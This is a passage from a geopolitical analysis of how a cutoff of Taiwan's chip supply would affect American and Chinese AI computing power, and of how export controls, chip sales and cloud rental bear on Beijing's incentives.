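In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China would expand its memory production enormously and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia makes now.

### A year without Taiwan

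A rough calculation shows how much each side would lose if nothing made or packaged in Taiwan got out for a year. It uses these assumptions:

- Nvidia makes 23 million H100-equivalents a year, and Google's own AI chips add 8 million. The second figure is four times the shipments for the third quarter of 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.
- The United States gets 72% of that supply.
- China gets 0.9 million from Huawei and the same amount from abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a projection that domestic suppliers would meet about half of China's demand for high-end AI chips in 2026.
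- Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million installed worldwide describes the end of 2025, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China.
- Chinese fabs keep running, and chips already installed keep working.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at the end of 2026 | 35 | 3.5 |
| New chips in a normal year | 22 | 1.8 |
| New chips lost without Taiwan | 22 | 0.9 |
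| Installed after a normal year | 57 | 5.3 |
| Installed after a year without Taiwan | 35 | 4.4 |

The United States would lose about 25 times as much new computing power as China, so the fourth premise is right about AI chips. But the country would still have about eight times as much computing power as China at the end of the year, compared with about eleven times if nothing had happened.

The American loss would probably be larger than the table shows, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the United States would forgo about 55 million H100-equivalents. China might also do worse, because Huawei's supply of foreign memory chips is running out and sanctions could cut Chinese fabs off from spare parts.

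American AI companies could also make better use of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that organizations other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI computing power. In an emergency, Washington or the cloud companies could move some of it to those developers, so their research might continue to grow for a while even if total capacity did not.

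If all of Arizona's output, at the low figure of 10,000 wafers a month, went to Blackwell chips, and someone outside Taiwan could package them, the United States would still get about 7 million H100-equivalents. Its lead would return to more than nine to one.

If the United States got no new chips for years, China would probably not catch up until 2030 or 2031, even in Epoch AI's optimistic case. To overtake the United States this way, Beijing would have to keep Taiwan's chips off the market for about four years without a war that wrecked China's own fabs.

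The fourth premise looks weaker once chips other than AI chips are included. In a study that includes a Taiwan shock, Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as America's. Chinese factories use Taiwanese chips in many products unrelated to AI.

### Coercion or destruction

Given these numbers, a quarantine would be a poor way to slow American AI. A limited quarantine would last weeks, and delaying some data centers that long would not change which country leads in AI. China would need a blockade to stop the chip flights for longer. If China were serious about denying America these chips, destroying the fabs would be more effective than inspecting freighters.

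China could instead sabotage rival AI projects. Hendrycks and his coauthors spend much of their paper on how states could do this to each other, starting with covert cyberattacks. Such attacks are cheaper than a blockade and easier to deny, and they don't have to interrupt the supply of chips to Chinese phone makers.

Competition over AI affects coercion mainly by making a threat to chip supplies more valuable. Even a hint that processor shipments might stop would frighten AI investors and give Beijing leverage, which it could use to seek looser export controls or fewer arms sales to Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* makes the related point that controls meant to preserve an American lead end up as bargaining chips.

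But the same dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to fight for the supply. Sherry Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. If she is right, AI makes a threat against Taiwan's chips more powerful but also more dangerous to use. A cautious Chinese government would then prefer mild pressure that does not disrupt flights carrying chips.

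### Reasons to wait

China might gain more by waiting. Its chip and memory makers are growing fast, and each year of growth makes it less dependent on Taiwan. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwanese manufacturing first.

The growth of chipmaking in Arizona reduces what China could gain from cutting off Taiwan's chips, which fits the closing window that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. But the growth of SMIC and China's memory makers also reduces what China would lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that America can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Huawei will probably still be far behind Nvidia then, so neither country looks likely to end its dependence on Taiwan much sooner than the other, and neither trend gives Beijing a clear best year to act.

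Building fabs in America would not free the United States from Chinese pressure either. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from China (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). Beijing could therefore use export restrictions against a fab in Phoenix.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list other reasons for delay, including China's weak property market, youth unemployment and doubts about its military's readiness. They also say politics will matter most in Beijing's decision.

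### An older aim

The Chinese Communist Party wanted Taiwan decades before anyone made AI chips there. Hsiao stresses that Xi has tied his legacy to unification regardless of Taiwan's economic value. She adds that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. She reasons that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its fabs, it would be strange to reduce Chinese companies' reliance on them.

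That is a good reason to doubt that China would attack to own the fabs, but it gives little reason to doubt that China would attack to deny them to America. A government planning to cut off Taiwan's chips would first want its own companies to stop needing them, and the proposed rule would help with that. The rule also has a simpler explanation, since Washington already restricts what TSMC can make for Chinese customers and Beijing wants business for SMIC.

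China has claimed Taiwan for 75 years, but competition over AI could still affect when it acts on that claim. Nothing in China's record suggests that chip shipments have set the timing so far. Beijing has increased pressure on Taiwan whenever a president or a foreign visit displeased it, and it explained its 2026 patrols by pointing to talks between Japan and the Philippines.

### Whether selling chips to China restrains it

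If China loses little when Taiwan's chip supply is cut off, one remedy might be to sell China more chips. Huang and others who favor sales say that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't recommend sales, but their account gives this view some support, because they think export controls have weakened the protection that Taiwan used to get from its chip industry.

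Opponents reply that selling the chips would strengthen China, the country the sales are meant to restrain. The H200 is far more powerful than any other AI chip that American companies sell to China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If the first two premises hold, helping China catch up would be a large concession for a little caution in the Taiwan Strait. It might also reduce Beijing's fear of falling hopelessly behind, on which the whole argument depends.

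Chip sales also create little dependence because chips last for years. A country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, whereas a country cut off from oil runs short within months. The memory chips China bought before the 2024 controls kept Huawei supplied for about two years. If Beijing were planning a move against Taiwan, it could buy as many H200s as Washington allowed and act afterward. Only the prospect of losing access to the next generation of chips would deter it, and so far Beijing has discouraged its companies from relying on American chips at all.

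Renting computing power to Chinese companies would be a better restraint than selling them chips, because an American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer within hours. Rhodium Group examined a policy under which Chinese companies get their foreign computing power through large American cloud providers. Under that policy, American computing power would peak at seven times China's in 2027, then fall to five or three times by 2030, depending on how well China's own production goes. With strict enforcement and no H200 sales, it would reach twelve times China's in 2027 and between five and seventeen times by 2030.

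Rhodium counts computing power differently from the table above, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Still, a deal with Washington could narrow the gap at least as much as a year without Taiwan's chips would, with no risk of war. As long as such a deal looks possible, Beijing has a good reason to bargain over export controls instead of interfering with the chip flights. Strict controls remove that alternative, but they also leave China with less computing power to exploit any disruption, so it is hard to say whether strict or looser controls make coercion more likely. Either policy probably has a much smaller effect than Taiwan's 2028 election.

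### What would shift the balance

The most useful sign to watch for on the American side will be the first large batch of AI processors that TSMC or another company both makes and packages outside Taiwan. After that, a cutoff from Taiwan would do much less harm to American AI, and China would have less reason to attempt or threaten one.

In China, the main indicator to watch is production of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to it by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT reaches those levels early, while chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, China could withstand a cutoff much better than America could. A ban on foreign foundries or a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei's chips would also suggest that China was better able to withstand one.

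The first premise would also be much harder to dismiss if Chinese leaders began to describe an American AI breakthrough as a threat to China's survival.

A Chinese demand for the cargo lists of freight flights leaving Taoyuan would be the clearest warning, because it would be the first strong evidence that Beijing had chips in mind.
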